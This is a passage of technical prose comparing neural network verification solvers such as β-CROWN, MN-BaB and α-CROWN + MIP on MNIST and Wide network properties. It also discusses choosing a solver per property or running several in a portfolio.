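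The GPU tools, β-CROWN, MN-BaB and BaDNB (an implementation of De Palma and colleagues' method), solved more properties in total, but all three solved only 948 of the 2,308 MNIST properties that at least one of them solved. König and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN were both competitive on fully connected networks but each solved many instances that the other did not.

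It is still unclear whether MIP contributes anything to a portfolio that other methods do not. König and colleagues left out MIPVerify because the common interface they used did not support it for robustness properties. MN-BaB can switch to a full MIP encoding, but the totals do not show how many properties it solved that way. The clearest evidence that MIP contributes is still the two properties on the Wide network that α-CROWN + MIP solved and β-CROWN did not.

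### Choosing a solver or running several

A user can exploit these differences by predicting the best solver for each property or by running several solvers in parallel. Prediction requires a model trained on features of the network and the property, and a wrong choice can waste the whole time limit. Running solvers in parallel avoids the need for prediction but uses more hardware. König and colleagues stress that a fair test must give a portfolio of solvers the same total computing resources as a single solver.

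Running solvers in turn often adds little time, because a fast solver takes only seconds on most properties it can decide. In the Wide results, β-CROWN decided 98 of the 100 properties in about 10 minutes altogether, so a limit of 12 minutes per property would not have cut off any of them. The other two would then go to α-CROWN + MIP, which solved every property within an hour. Even if both took the full hour, the mean over all 100 properties would be about 93 seconds, less than half the mean of α-CROWN + MIP alone and only 15 seconds more than that of β-CROWN alone.

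The best time to switch from α,β-CROWN to partial MIP depends on the network. Liao and colleagues switch early, which works where α,β-CROWN rarely solves an instance after the first few seconds. On networks like those in the certified training benchmark, where α,β-CROWN needed several minutes for some proofs, switching that early would interrupt searches that were about to succeed.
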